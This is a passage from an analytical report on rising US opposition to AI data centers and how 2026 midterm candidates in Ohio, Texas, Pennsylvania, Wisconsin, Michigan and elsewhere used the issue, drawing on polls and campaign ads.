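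Other pollsters also found rising opposition to local data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported a 12-point increase in four months. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found a larger increase since December (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). In Politico's regular poll, opposition to a data center within three miles of the respondent's home rose from 28 percent in January to 41 percent in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). It later reached 50 percent, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026).

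| Poll | Respondents | Location in the question | First result: opposed | Later results: opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Voters nationwide | Near where you live | 42% (September 2025) | 52% (early 2026), 75% (August 2026) |
| Boudreau, for Navigator | Americans | Local community | 32% (December 2025) | 58% (September 2026) |
| Politico | Americans | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 41% (July), 50% (October) |
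| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Adult citizens, 1,320 in the summer | Your area | 49% (February and March 2026) | 61% (June 16 to July 19) |

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported the highest early figure for opposition. In its March 2–18 survey, 71 percent opposed building an AI data center in their local area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

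Gallup's 71 percent and Annenberg's 49 percent come from about the same weeks. Most of the difference is probably due to the answers on offer. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and about 30 percent did not take a side in the spring. Among those who did, the share opposed was

49 ÷ (49 + 21) = 70 percent

The same calculation gives a little under three quarters for Gallup's poll, where barely a quarter were in favor. By the summer, Annenberg's figure was 81 percent. Opinion leaned the same way in both polls, and Annenberg's also shows how many people were undecided.

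News reports kept citing the Gallup figure long after March. Newsweek's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) still cited it on October 30, along with a September CNN poll in which over 75 percent of people had fears and concerns about the growth of AI.

The timing suggests that campaigns followed opinion more than they led it. Heatmap recorded its first sharp drop in support early in the year, when NPR could find only a handful of ads mentioning data centers. Annenberg's second survey ended before the heaviest spending began. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster quoted in The Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), called the opposition a "bottom up, organic movement". Ads may have contributed to the later rise in Politico's poll, from 41 to 50 percent between July and October, but so may protests and news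 coverage in those months.

### Opposition beyond the neighborhood

By the autumn, many Americans objected to data centers even far from their own homes, so statewide ads could be a worthwhile investment. About two thirds opposed building new data centers anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). ABC conducted the poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos, surveying 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13.

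In February, a majority in Politico's poll still backed building data centers in the United States, E&E News reported. Support was already lower in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), which surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7. Fewer than four in ten wanted data centers built nationally, and even fewer wanted them in their own communities.

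YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports that in late August, 51 percent thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20 percent thought they were good. Some people evidently objected only to having data centers nearby, but most opponents objected to building them elsewhere too. In Pennsylvania, where both candidates for governor used the issue, six in ten likely voters did not want the country to build data centers for AI at all, according to The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026).

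A June poll by Milltown found the reverse of the usual "not in my backyard" pattern. Slightly more people supported a data center near their home (38 percent) than opposed one (34 percent), yet 49 percent wanted a moratorium on new construction and only 16 percent were against it (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026). The local result differs from other polls that summer, but the support for a pause is consistent with them. In a July poll of 3,424 adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, most people in both parties wanted to limit the number of new facilities (Labow, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, 2026).

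More people also came to see data centers as harmful in several ways. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compared a Pew survey of 10,548 adults, conducted from July 20 to August 9, with one from January. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 percent. It rose from 38 to 50 percent for home energy costs and from 39 to 54 percent for the environment. Far fewer people thought they were bad for local jobs, but that share rose too, from 15 to 24 percent.

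### An issue neither party owned

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rival to handle that issue. A candidate who advertises on the other party's issue may only remind voters why they prefer the opponent. In October, Americans trusted Democrats over Republicans on health care by 44 to 21 percent, so a Republican had little to gain from raising it. On AI, Ipsos (2026) found that 26 percent trusted Democrats, 19 percent trusted Republicans, and 49 percent trusted neither, the largest "neither" share for any of the poll's 13 issues.

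Ipsos asked about AI rather than data centers, but both parties' records on data centers were just as mixed. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, said in June 2025 that he was "proud" of a $20 billion Amazon data center investment. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, boasted of a $40 billion investment by Google less than a year before midterm candidates began campaigning against such projects. Governors of both parties had spent years recruiting the industry, and their challengers could now use their statements against them.

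Attacking data centers also carried little risk of offending a candidate's own voters. In Annenberg's summer poll, 69 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of independents opposed a new data center in their area. Boudreau's September figures were 63, 53 and 56 percent.

Democrats saw a way to reach voters who usually ignore them. Zac McCrary, a Democratic pollster, told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Inquirer, that the issue offered a rare opening in rural areas and small towns that were resisting data center construction. William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, described supporters ranging from environmentalists to people who had voted for Trump three times.

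Republicans mostly needed to protect themselves from the charge, and some used the issue to show independence from the president, whose position was unpopular. Lawrence's opponent, Representative Tom Barrett, claimed in an ad to have "stood up to my own party" by voting against tax money for data centers. Sam Chen, a Republican strategist in Pennsylvania, recommended the same approach to other conservatives, telling Politico that breaking with Trump would show voters they were "not a puppet".

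Electric bills were a safer subject for candidates than the environment. In January, half of Democrats but only 31 percent of Republicans thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The gap was smaller on home energy costs, where 44 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans thought the effect was mostly bad. In the Florida primary, Byron Donalds promised to protect the state from data centers that "jack up utility rates". He presented this as agreement with Trump, whose administration had asked companies to pledge not to raise people's bills.

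The issue soon became more partisan. In Politico's poll, opposition to a nearby data center rose between January and July from 33 to 53 percent among Harris voters and from 26 to 33 percent among Trump voters, widening the gap from 7 points to 20. By October, nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January, and 44 percent named Democrats as the party that would stop local projects.

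Trump's support for the industry probably sped this up. Respondents in the February poll changed their views noticeably when the pollster linked data centers to him. Democrats had more to gain from the attack as the autumn went on, which fits their growing share of the spending. Politico counted 579 ads mentioning data centers in competitive races for Congress and governor, and Democrats ran almost 80 percent of them.

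### Was the opposition broad but shallow?

People can dislike something without letting it decide their vote. When Boudreau asked Americans in September to name priorities for the president and Congress, 16 percent chose AI, up from 7 percent in December. Far more chose inflation and the cost of living (60 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (38 percent).

Many opponents of data centers had little direct experience of them. In the Milltown poll, only 8 percent of opponents knew of one near their home. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported in June that most Americans felt they did not know a lot about data centers, and that this was part of what made them uneasy. Even in late October, after most of the advertising, 46 percent of people in Politico's poll did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centers, so they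 could hardly choose between candidates on that basis.

McCrary told Egan, in *Data Centers Are Suddenly Everywhere in Democratic Campaigns*, that voters "were already looking for a fight over high utility bills" when data centers gave them a target. On this view, the 16 percent understates how much the issue matters, because someone angry about an electric bill would choose the cost of living from a list of priorities even if they blamed data centers for the bill. Whether data centers did raise bills is a separate question. Boudreau found that higher energy use and utility costs were the most common worry about data centers, at 44 percent, followed by water scarcity at 38 percent.

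Gallup's results fit this less well. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, but only about one in five mentioned economic harm, including higher bills. In the March survey, opposition was 26 points higher among people who worried about the environment than among those who didn't, but only 8 points higher among people who worried about the supply and price of energy. People seem more likely to cite bills when a pollster lists them as an option. Ads also bring up the subject for people, so bills could still work well as a campaign issue even if they weren't the original reason for most people's opposition.

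Greenberg thought the data centers stood for something larger because "billionaires are building them" and many people already distrusted Big Tech. Brookings also linked the backlash to inequality and the fear of losing work to AI, and pointed out that people can fight a local permit much more easily than a technology. In ITIF (2026), a survey of 2,007 adults for a Washington technology think tank, Seb Wride of the polling company Public First said developers were on the front line of "an otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI".

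The polls only partly support the idea that people oppose data centers as a symbol of AI. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers jumped while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People who used AI often were much more hopeful about it than people who never did, yet 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers. If data centers were simply a symbol of AI, that gap should have been wider. But Boudreau found that favorable opinion of AI had fallen from 49 percent to 42 percent since December, so opposition to data centers and dislike of AI may have grown together over a longer period.

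In *The year tech started losing*, David Weigel (2026) argues that voters wanted to slow change down and were looking for candidates who would protect their jobs, homes and time. This explanation better fits people who use AI every day, since they can find a chatbot useful and still want those things. It would also explain why both Republicans and Democrats found an audience, though it is a columnist's reading of the public mood and hard to test.

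### How campaigns test a message

Campaigns don't have to rely on such interpretations, because they can run experiments. A pollster recruits several thousand people online and assigns each of them at random to a group. One group watches an ad about data centers, another might watch one about health care, and a control group watches something with no political content. Everyone then answers the same questions, including how they plan to vote. Since only chance decided who saw which video, the groups should otherwise be alike, and the effect of an ad is a simple difference:

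effect = candidate's support among those who saw the ad − support in the control group

If 50 percent of the control group backs a candidate and 52 percent of the ad's viewers do, the estimated effect is 2 points. But with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.4 points, so the result could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take roughly 19,000 people per group. Even a large test measures the effect on people who have just watched the whole ad and haven't heard the other side's reply.

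Campaigns usually keep these results private. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) describes a related test, which the progressive firm ran in January and February for Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group. The 5,428 respondents compared concerns about data centers in randomly chosen pairs. When utility costs were in the pair, respondents picked them 64 percent of the time, while an average concern would be picked half the time. This is good evidence about which complaint a campaign should lead with, and it was available months before most of the ads were made, but it doesn't measure whether those ads changed anyone's vote.

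Politico's October poll described candidates and varied their party, which more closely resembled the choice voters make. When the candidate opposed a local data center, 47 percent of people said they would be more likely to support a Democrat, and 36 percent said the same of a Republican. When the candidate supported one, 41 percent said they would be less likely to back a Republican, and 39 percent said the same of a Democrat. Supporting a data center thus appeared to hurt candidates of both parties about equally, while opposing one helped Democrats more.

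That would give both parties a reason to avoid seeming friendly to the industry, and Democrats an additional reason to buy ads. But people are poor judges of what would change their vote. A loyal Democrat may claim to be "more likely" to support a Democrat who opposes data centers, even if they would have voted for that candidate anyway. Some of the 11-point difference may exist only because strong opponents of data centers already tend to be Democrats.

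### The Republican memo on Ohio

A National Republican Senatorial Committee memo from August 2026 became the most quoted evidence that the attack was working. The one-page memo, titled "Ohio Data Center Risk", went privately to leading AI companies before Axios obtained it. It said data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", and called them Sherrod Brown's "de facto opponent". A Fox News poll the week before had Brown ahead by 8 points.

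The committee wanted the companies to repair the industry's reputation. It said data centers would continue to dominate the race until the companies explained "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". Otherwise, it warned, the campaign against data centers would spread "far beyond Ohio". The New York Times called the memo a desperate plea for a wealthy industry to finance an advertising campaign.

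The private memo's admission that the attack was working is weak evidence of how the ads affected voters. The memo was meant to raise money from the companies, which had more reason to spend if Husted seemed to be in greater danger. Blaming data centers also drew attention away from other explanations for his trouble, such as a difficult year for the president's party and an opponent who had already represented Ohio in the Senate.

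The poll doesn't settle the matter either, since it showed that Husted was behind but not why. By October 30, Brown led by 2.6 points in the RealClear Polling average, although Democrats had by then spent heavily on data center ads in the state. A single poll and an average aren't comparable enough to prove that Husted had recovered, but the figures give little sign that the attack was doing steadily more damage.

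Republicans' actions are better evidence that they took the threat seriously. Husted sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for grid upgrades for data centers. Abbott, who had praised Google's investment, ordered an audit of data centers seeking permits and called for ending some of their tax incentives. The Republican polling firm Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026) listed data centers among the forces shaping the electorate a week before the memo became public. These examples show what Republican politicians and their advisers believed about voters, but voters may have cared less than the politicians and advisers feared.

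### Why some strategists thought it risky for Democrats

Egan's August 3 article in The Bulwark called data centers a risky issue for the party using them most. One danger was that Trump would change sides. McKenzie Wilson, a strategist at Blue Rose Research, expected the issue to hurt Republicans but warned that Trump was "very prone" to switching "on unpopular issues". In late October he moved slightly in that direction, urging developers to pay nearby communities a "dividend" and claiming that unpopular projects became "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck".

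He may have exaggerated, but opinion seemed to depend partly on the terms. Many people in Politico's February poll would have accepted a local data center even if it raised their electric bills slightly. In June, Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) called voters' views "deeply fluid" and found voters receptive to projects that ran on wind and solar power. Global Strategy Group was working for Climate Power, which had an interest in that finding. If companies offered better terms, Democrats who had built campaigns around stopping data centers could lose some of their support.

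Jobs were a more immediate difficulty. Construction unions, important allies of the Democrats, have supported many data center projects because the projects employ electricians, pipefitters and other building workers. Among the minority in Gallup's survey who wanted a data center in their area, 55 percent gave jobs as a reason. A candidate could demand that companies pay for their own electricity without threatening that work, but a moratorium would stop it.

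Democrats disagreed about how tightly to restrict data centers. In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong demanded a moratorium, while David Crowley, who narrowly beat her for the nomination for governor, preferred to let communities decide under state restrictions. David Jolly in Florida and William Lawrence in Michigan wanted construction to stop.

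## How did each party present the other as the AI industry's servant?

Most of the attacks accused an opponent of working for the AI industry instead of for voters. As evidence, campaigns cited the opponent's record in office, campaign funding, and association with particular executives or political allies. Democrats used all three kinds of evidence, while Republicans running against Democrats mostly attacked records. Republicans could hardly criticize friendships with technology executives while President Trump was urging states to build data centers and after those executives had stood behind him at his inauguration.

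The best-known examples may exaggerate this contrast because many come from Tech Oversight Project, which wants Democrats to keep using the message and had little reason to highlight Republican ads.

### Jon Husted's record in Ohio

In mid-July, Sherrod Brown's campaign released an ad that opens by calling Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Cleveland.com had already used the phrase in March, as Downs (2026) noted in *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* According to the news site Signal Ohio, the narrator then accuses Husted of cutting "sweetheart tax deals" and fast-tracking approvals while residents' electricity bills exploded. As evidence, the ad includes a clip of a speaker introducing Husted at an event and mentioning data centers, judging by the transcript in WOSU's *Ad targets Husted on data center support* (2026).

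The ad ends by asking, "Who's he really working for?" The question let Brown raise suspicion about Husted's motives without naming anyone who had paid him, though a politician who recruits an unpopular industry may simply believe that it will bring jobs. Signal Ohio pointed out that Brown also didn't say what he would do differently.

Husted's record offered plenty of material for such an ad. He was lieutenant governor from 2019 until January 2025, when Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to the Senate. A month after becoming lieutenant governor, he welcomed a $600 million Google data center as a sign that Ohio was becoming "the tech capital of the Midwest". He issued similar statements about a $7.8 billion Amazon investment in 2023 and another $2.3 billion from Google in 2024, according to Sivaraman's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers*. He backed the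 state's tax breaks but didn't start them. The legislature had passed the main exemption in 2011, and Amazon and Meta had both received deals before he became lieutenant governor.

Brown repeatedly campaigned on data centers. WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat* (2026) quotes an ad that accuses Husted of having "force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities" to Ohio. Brown also promised in one of his summer ads to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity.

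Husted struggled to settle on an answer. On July 22 he defended data centers on a conservative podcast, saying that everyone online uses them and that "when we look in the mirror, we are the problem". By the end of the month he said the companies had "earned that backlash". Donaldson (2026) reported in *Ohio’s U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* that he also said the state should stop awarding the large sales tax break he had once backed. In an interview quoted by NPR, Husted said his position was "not really a shift" because he had always made the companies pay local property taxes.

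Part of Husted's position did predate Brown's ads. In February, five months before the first ad, Husted had said that data centers should produce their own electricity and recycle their water, according to WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried about Ohio’s U.S. Senate*. His change on tax breaks is harder to explain without Brown, because he announced it about two weeks after the ads began and it abandoned the policy they attacked.

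On July 20, about a week after the first ad, Husted introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act, which his campaign described as legislation "requiring data center companies to pay for the power they use". The bill would require states to consider standards under which customers needing at least 100 megawatts pay for the power plants and lines that serve them, according to *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026), a press release from Sen. Jon Husted's office. States could still reject the standards, so the bill is weaker than his campaign's description. Experts told Sivaraman that federal legislation would do little to lower electricity bills in any case, since state commissions and regional grid operators have most of the control over them.

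Husted's spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, also cited a White House event he had attended in March. She told Signal Ohio that Trump had signed "an executive order requiring" data center companies to fund their own power, but Husted's own office called the document a pledge. In both cases, the campaign made an optional measure sound mandatory. The event was also awkward to cite because Elon Musk was among the executives making the promise, and Democrats in other states were using his name against Republicans.

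Republicans tried to turn the charge back on Brown. As a senator, he had welcomed Amazon's data center business to central Ohio in a 2015 press release, and in 2010 he had secured $2.8 million for research on cooling large data centers with water. Natoce told Downs that Brown "had three decades in Congress to lead on this issue" and did nothing. The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican candidates, also publicized the 2015 press release.

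The accusation of opportunism is fair, since Brown had said very little about data centers before 2026. But one press release hardly compares with six years of recruiting the industry. Republicans don't seem to have had much faith in the argument either. By Otterbein and Thompson's count, they spent nothing on data center ads in Ohio during the general election.

By August the two candidates held nearly the same positions. Both would end the tax breaks, have companies pay for their own power and let local communities decide whether to allow data centers. Brown didn't call for a moratorium, probably partly because of unions. The head of a Columbus building trades council estimated that data centers accounted for at least 40 percent of its members' working hours, and Ohio's statewide trades council had endorsed Brown in March.

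Austin Baurichter, a lawyer who volunteers for a group trying to put a moratorium on Ohio's 2027 ballot, found both candidates' promises inadequate and compared them to handing an umbrella to someone drowning in a flood. Republican strategists would have preferred a more radical opponent than Brown, who didn't want to stop data center construction altogether. In its August memo, the Senate committee claimed that voters "by overwhelming margins" favored a Republican who wanted local votes on data centers over a Democrat who wanted to halt all construction.

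### Republican attacks on Democratic records

In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro was the kind of target for Republicans that Husted was for Democrats. He had declared the state "all in on AI" in 2025, and as governor he couldn't easily claim that someone else was in charge. Stacy Garrity, his Republican opponent, said he had welcomed developers with a "red carpet", and in her ad she attacked him for "data centers in our backyards".

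Shapiro responded on August 18 by signing an executive order that imposed what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation" against "predatory developers". He then ran his own ad calling Garrity the "number one fan of data centers", The Inquirer reported.

Axios and Brookings present the order as a response to Garrity's criticism. Her ads were probably not the main reason, since her campaign could afford only a small fraction of Shapiro's airtime. Shapiro said that he had "heard loud and clear from the people of Pennsylvania", and polls there gave him enough reason to change his position. After the order, Garrity was attacking a position he no longer held. His attack on her had less basis, because she had never been governor and could only have praised data centers, while he had helped bring them to the state.

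In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany began with a positive ad in which he stood in a field beside a cow and promised to protect the state's farms from technology developers, according to *Hated big tech* (2026), an account of the campaign in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. After David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, won the Democratic nomination, Tiffany switched to attacking him as "Data center David".

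Tiffany also posted clips of Crowley answering questions about data centers. Crowley had just beaten Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who wanted a moratorium, and many of Hong's supporters shared the clips and condemned him, according to a Semafor report quoted in Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'*. Posting the clips was a clever way to exploit a divided opposition, since they reminded Hong's voters why they had opposed Crowley even though Tiffany, a conservative congressman, was unlikely to persuade them that he shared their politics.

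Those voters learned little from the clips about where Tiffany stood. He didn't support a moratorium either, and a few months earlier he had called data centers "exciting new technology". Semafor judged the policy differences between the two men minor, since both wanted communities to have a say and companies to pay for their electricity. Tiffany now wanted to repeal the state's tax incentives as well, but lawmakers of both parties had passed them.

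Crowley answered with the ad in which he demands to "make them pay" as the words "Big Tech" appear on screen. He didn't defend data centers or spend the ad disputing the nickname. He joined the attack on the industry, and by talking about companies instead of data centers, he moved the argument away from his own answers about local projects. He could also compete for Hong's voters without accepting the moratorium he had opposed in the primary.

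### The opponent's donors

Brown's ads did not explain why Husted had helped data centers. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat challenging Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, suggested that Abbott had helped them because of donations. In an August ad, her campaign claimed that he "took $20 million in campaign donations from data center executives and companies" and gave them billions in tax breaks.

Gina Hinojosa's campaign spent a six-figure sum to run a 30-second ad called "Abbott Intelligence" on cable in Lubbock, Amarillo, Odessa and other rural markets, according to its *Hinojosa Releases Data Center Ad Targeting Rural Markets* (2026). This appears to be the ad that opens with someone asking a chatbot, "Why is my electric bill going up?" The chatbot blames Abbott and data centers. Democrats rarely do well in rural Texas, but Politico found that Abbott was losing support there over data centers and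 a planned $33 billion expansion of power lines. The campaign circulated the Politico story in *Hinojosa Releases Data Center Ad as Abbott Bleeds Support from Rural Texans* (2026).

The campaign's press release was more carefully worded than its ad. It attributed the $20 million to "donors with major stakes in data centers", a much larger group than data center executives and companies. The Houston Chronicle had named some of Abbott's supporters who were investing in the boom, including Ed Roski Jr., a real estate magnate who gave him $1 million in April, and Kelcy Warren, an energy executive who gave $500,000 in June. Such donors may well want more data centers, but they probably also had other reasons to support a Republican governor, and the ad's wording hides that possibility.

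Abbott turned against data centers in rural areas in June, before the ad ran. Over the summer he announced standards for their water and electricity use and called for an end to some of their tax incentives. In August he told the state's utility commission to audit every data center seeking a permit before it could proceed. The ad can't have caused the June change, but Hinojosa had been campaigning on the issue since the previous year, and she claimed credit. Her response in a campaign statement at the time, *Hinojosa on Abbott’s Data Center Reversal* (2026), was "Nice try," and she called him an arsonist.

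By late summer, data center companies were praising Abbott's plan, and Gina Hinojosa used their approval against him. "Guidelines from the governor aren't laws", she said in a campaign statement, *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026), adding that his donors liked it that way. She wanted him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. Her objection to the guidelines is a good one, but the audit was more than advice if projects had to wait for it. Abbott's spokeswoman, Catherine Frazier, replied that data center growth "cannot come at the expense of Texans' livelihoods".

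James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, faced an opponent who was harder to tie to the industry. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, had filed at least two dozen lawsuits against large technology companies in five years and won some of the largest settlements in the history of state litigation. Paxton campaigned on those cases and promised to protect children from Big Tech. A Talarico ad in Tech Oversight Project's collection still criticizes Paxton for taking donations from the companies.

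The lawsuits are some evidence against the idea that donors had bought Paxton's loyalty, but they concerned matters such as privacy and children's safety online. A donor could lose a privacy case and still hope for his help with data centers. The donations also fitted Talarico's broader portrayal of Paxton as corrupt. Talarico's first attack ad on the airwaves, called "Most Corrupt", was about Paxton's real estate and his 2023 impeachment by the Texas House, according to The Texas Tribune. The state Senate acquitted Paxton. Talarico had spent almost $29 million before that ad ran, nearly all of it on positive ads.

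In North Carolina, the ad attacking Laurie Buckhout for support from an AI industry super PAC relied on an even looser connection. Super PACs act independently of candidates, so Buckhout may not have asked for the help or even wanted it. The spending suggests that the group's backers preferred her to her opponent, but it doesn't show that she had promised them anything.

A leaked memo from the Republicans' Senate committee helped Brown tie Husted to AI industry donors. Brown's campaign manager, Patrick Eisenhauer, said that Husted was "begging his special-interest buddies" to save his campaign. The committee, not Husted, wrote the memo, and Husted's campaign dismissed the idea that data centers would decide the race. But the party was asking AI companies to help its candidate, which looked very much like the relationship Brown had been describing, and Democrats were soon using the memo to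 raise money.

### Musk, Bezos and Trump

Some ads linked candidates to billionaires without alleging that the billionaires had donated to them. An ad in Tech Oversight Project's collection linked Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, to Trump's billionaire donors, such as Elon Musk. An Arizona ad tied Representative Eli Crane to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and to "data center handouts". In Nebraska, an ad attacked Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

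Tech Oversight Project traces part of the Democratic message to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, which gave technology companies research tax breaks they had spent years lobbying for. The tax provision is dull and few voters would recognize it, so it is easier to film an ad around a familiar face such as Jeff Bezos's. A Republican who voted for the law could be attacked this way even in a district with no data centers, which helps explain how the message spread to so many House races. In Ohio, House Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, used the law against Representative Mike Turner, saying it had sped up data center construction in the state.

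Republicans had publicized some of these ties themselves. The party's House campaign committee sent a fundraising appeal thanking Musk for spending money to help Republicans. Democrats could say they were describing an alliance that both sides had advertised.

Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, told voters that Big Tech's data centers were raising their bills and linked her opponent, Senator Dan Sullivan, to higher costs. The link assumes that the companies drive up bills, that Republicans in Washington help the companies, and that Sullivan is one of those Republicans. The last two steps are weak grounds for blaming one senator. Darrell West of Brookings told NPR that the federal government "doesn't really play a role in permitting" new data centers. Husted was easier to blame because he had recruited data centers as a state official.

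Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, had no such record, and wrote in August that he "had no part in these past projects". But he was a billionaire, and Amy Acton used his wealth to tie him to the industry, referring to his "fellow big-tech billionaires". He answered, "I'm not 'pro-data center.' I'm pro-Ohio", and proposed a plan that went further than most Republican proposals. It would require companies to cover the electric bills of people living near their data centers, and would lower those residents' property taxes. Until the legislature passed such a law, he would use an executive order to halt approvals of new data centers.

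### Attacks within the parties

Primary candidates can't rely on party labels to show voters who is on their side, and several used data centers to do it. In Georgia's Republican race for governor, Georgians for Integrity had been attacking Burt Jones well before most campaigns took up data centers, so data centers look like a late addition to existing accusations of corruption against him. Jones lost to the billionaire Rick Jackson, which suggests that voters could dislike an industry's influence without rejecting every rich candidate.

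Chuck Gray, who won the Republican primary for Wyoming's open House seat in August, promised in his ads to "stop data centers" and called for a federal ban. He presented himself as the state's only defender against technology billionaires. His position was more radical than Brown's, Crowley's or Shapiro's, and it contradicted Trump, who said that if he were a governor or mayor he would want a data center in his community.

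Candidates in Democratic primaries more often disagreed about how far to go in opposing the industry. In Michigan, William Lawrence campaigned against data centers and won a House nomination over two Democrats who were more moderate. He told OPB that he hadn't planned to run on the issue, but developers had proposed four data centers in the district since he entered the race, and voters kept raising it. Abdul El-Sayed, who won the party's Senate nomination in the state, held a rally in front of a site where OpenAI and Oracle had broken ground two months earlier. He connected the project to his broader complaint about money in politics, much as Hinojosa did in Texas.

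These contests affected the general election. Crowley's refusal to back a moratorium helped set him apart from Hong in the primary, then gave Tiffany a line of attack against him. Lawrence avoided that problem because he already held the strictest position available, and he went straight into an ad attacking the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett.

### How far apart were the candidates?

Candidates offered four main remedies, some much harder on the industry than others. A moratorium is the harshest because it makes new projects wait. Ending tax breaks makes projects more expensive but leaves companies free to build. Local consent leaves the decision to towns and counties, some of which would still say yes. Ratepayer protection makes companies pay for the power plants and lines they need.

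| Race | Democrat | Republican | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Brown: end tax breaks, companies pay for power, local decision | Husted: end tax breaks for new projects, companies pay for power, local decision | Small |
| Ohio, governor | Acton: moratorium unless projects meet conditions, including union labor | Ramaswamy: halt until a law makes companies pay neighbors' electric bills | Mostly in the conditions |
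| Wisconsin, governor | Crowley: local decision with restrictions, companies pay for power | Tiffany: community input, companies pay for power, repeal tax incentives | Small |
| Texas, governor | Hinojosa: moratorium until the legislature acts | Abbott: audits, water and power standards, rural limits, fewer tax incentives | Moderate |
| Florida, governor | David Jolly: moratorium until the state has studied the effects | Byron Donalds: ratepayer protection, no data centers near homes | Large |
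| Michigan, Senate | El-Sayed: state and federal moratoriums | Mike Rogers: one-year moratorium | Small |
| Michigan, House (7th district) | Lawrence: moratorium | Barrett: no tax money for data centers | Large |

Ratepayer protection was the easiest promise for a candidate to make, but also the weakest evidence that they would stand up to the industry. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed Trump's version of it, and a major data center lobbying group supported such policies. A candidate could therefore promise to make data centers pay without asking for anything the companies had publicly refused. Joshua Basseches, who studies energy policy at Case Western Reserve University, told Sivaraman that he was glad to see both parties agree on something.

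The attacks best matched the candidates' policy differences in Florida and in Michigan's 7th district. In one of his first general election ads, Jolly listed data centers alongside crime as things Floridians "don't want" in their neighborhoods, and he wanted data center construction to stop. Donalds talked about AI's importance to the country's future and told an audience in Naples that he didn't want a data center near their homes or his, which left room for building them elsewhere in Florida.

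In Michigan, Barrett's ad about standing up to his own party made the two candidates sound closer than they were, because voting against public money for data centers is different from stopping their construction. The day before the ad began airing, Barrett campaigned with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect right now". Lawrence called Barrett's ad "outrageous".

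Texas is a less clear case. Abbott's audits could delay projects, and a broad enough audit might work somewhat like Hinojosa's moratorium. But the governor could end an audit or loosen a guideline at any time, while her plan would have paused construction until lawmakers wrote permanent rules.

Where the candidates agreed, as in Ohio's Senate race and in Wisconsin, the attacks were mainly about whom voters should trust. A promise made three months before an election is less credible from someone who spent years doing the opposite. Hinojosa raised this doubt about Abbott by asking what would happen on November 4, the day after the vote. It also applied to Shapiro, who had been proud of Amazon's investment a year before he denounced predatory developers, and to Tiffany, who had been enthusiastic about the "exciting new technology" only a few months earlier.

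## Whom did the AI industry fund?

The AI industry paid for ads supporting candidates of both parties, and parts of the industry spent heavily against each other. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs whose main donors are OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation of AI. The rival Public First network, which has ties to the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two networks together spent about $64 million supporting and opposing federal candidates, more than a third of it in one Democratic primary in New York.

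Little of this money had to do with data centers. Both networks cared mainly about laws on AI itself, and they mostly stayed out of the close general election races where candidates were accusing each other of serving the industry.

### Two networks on opposite sides of regulation

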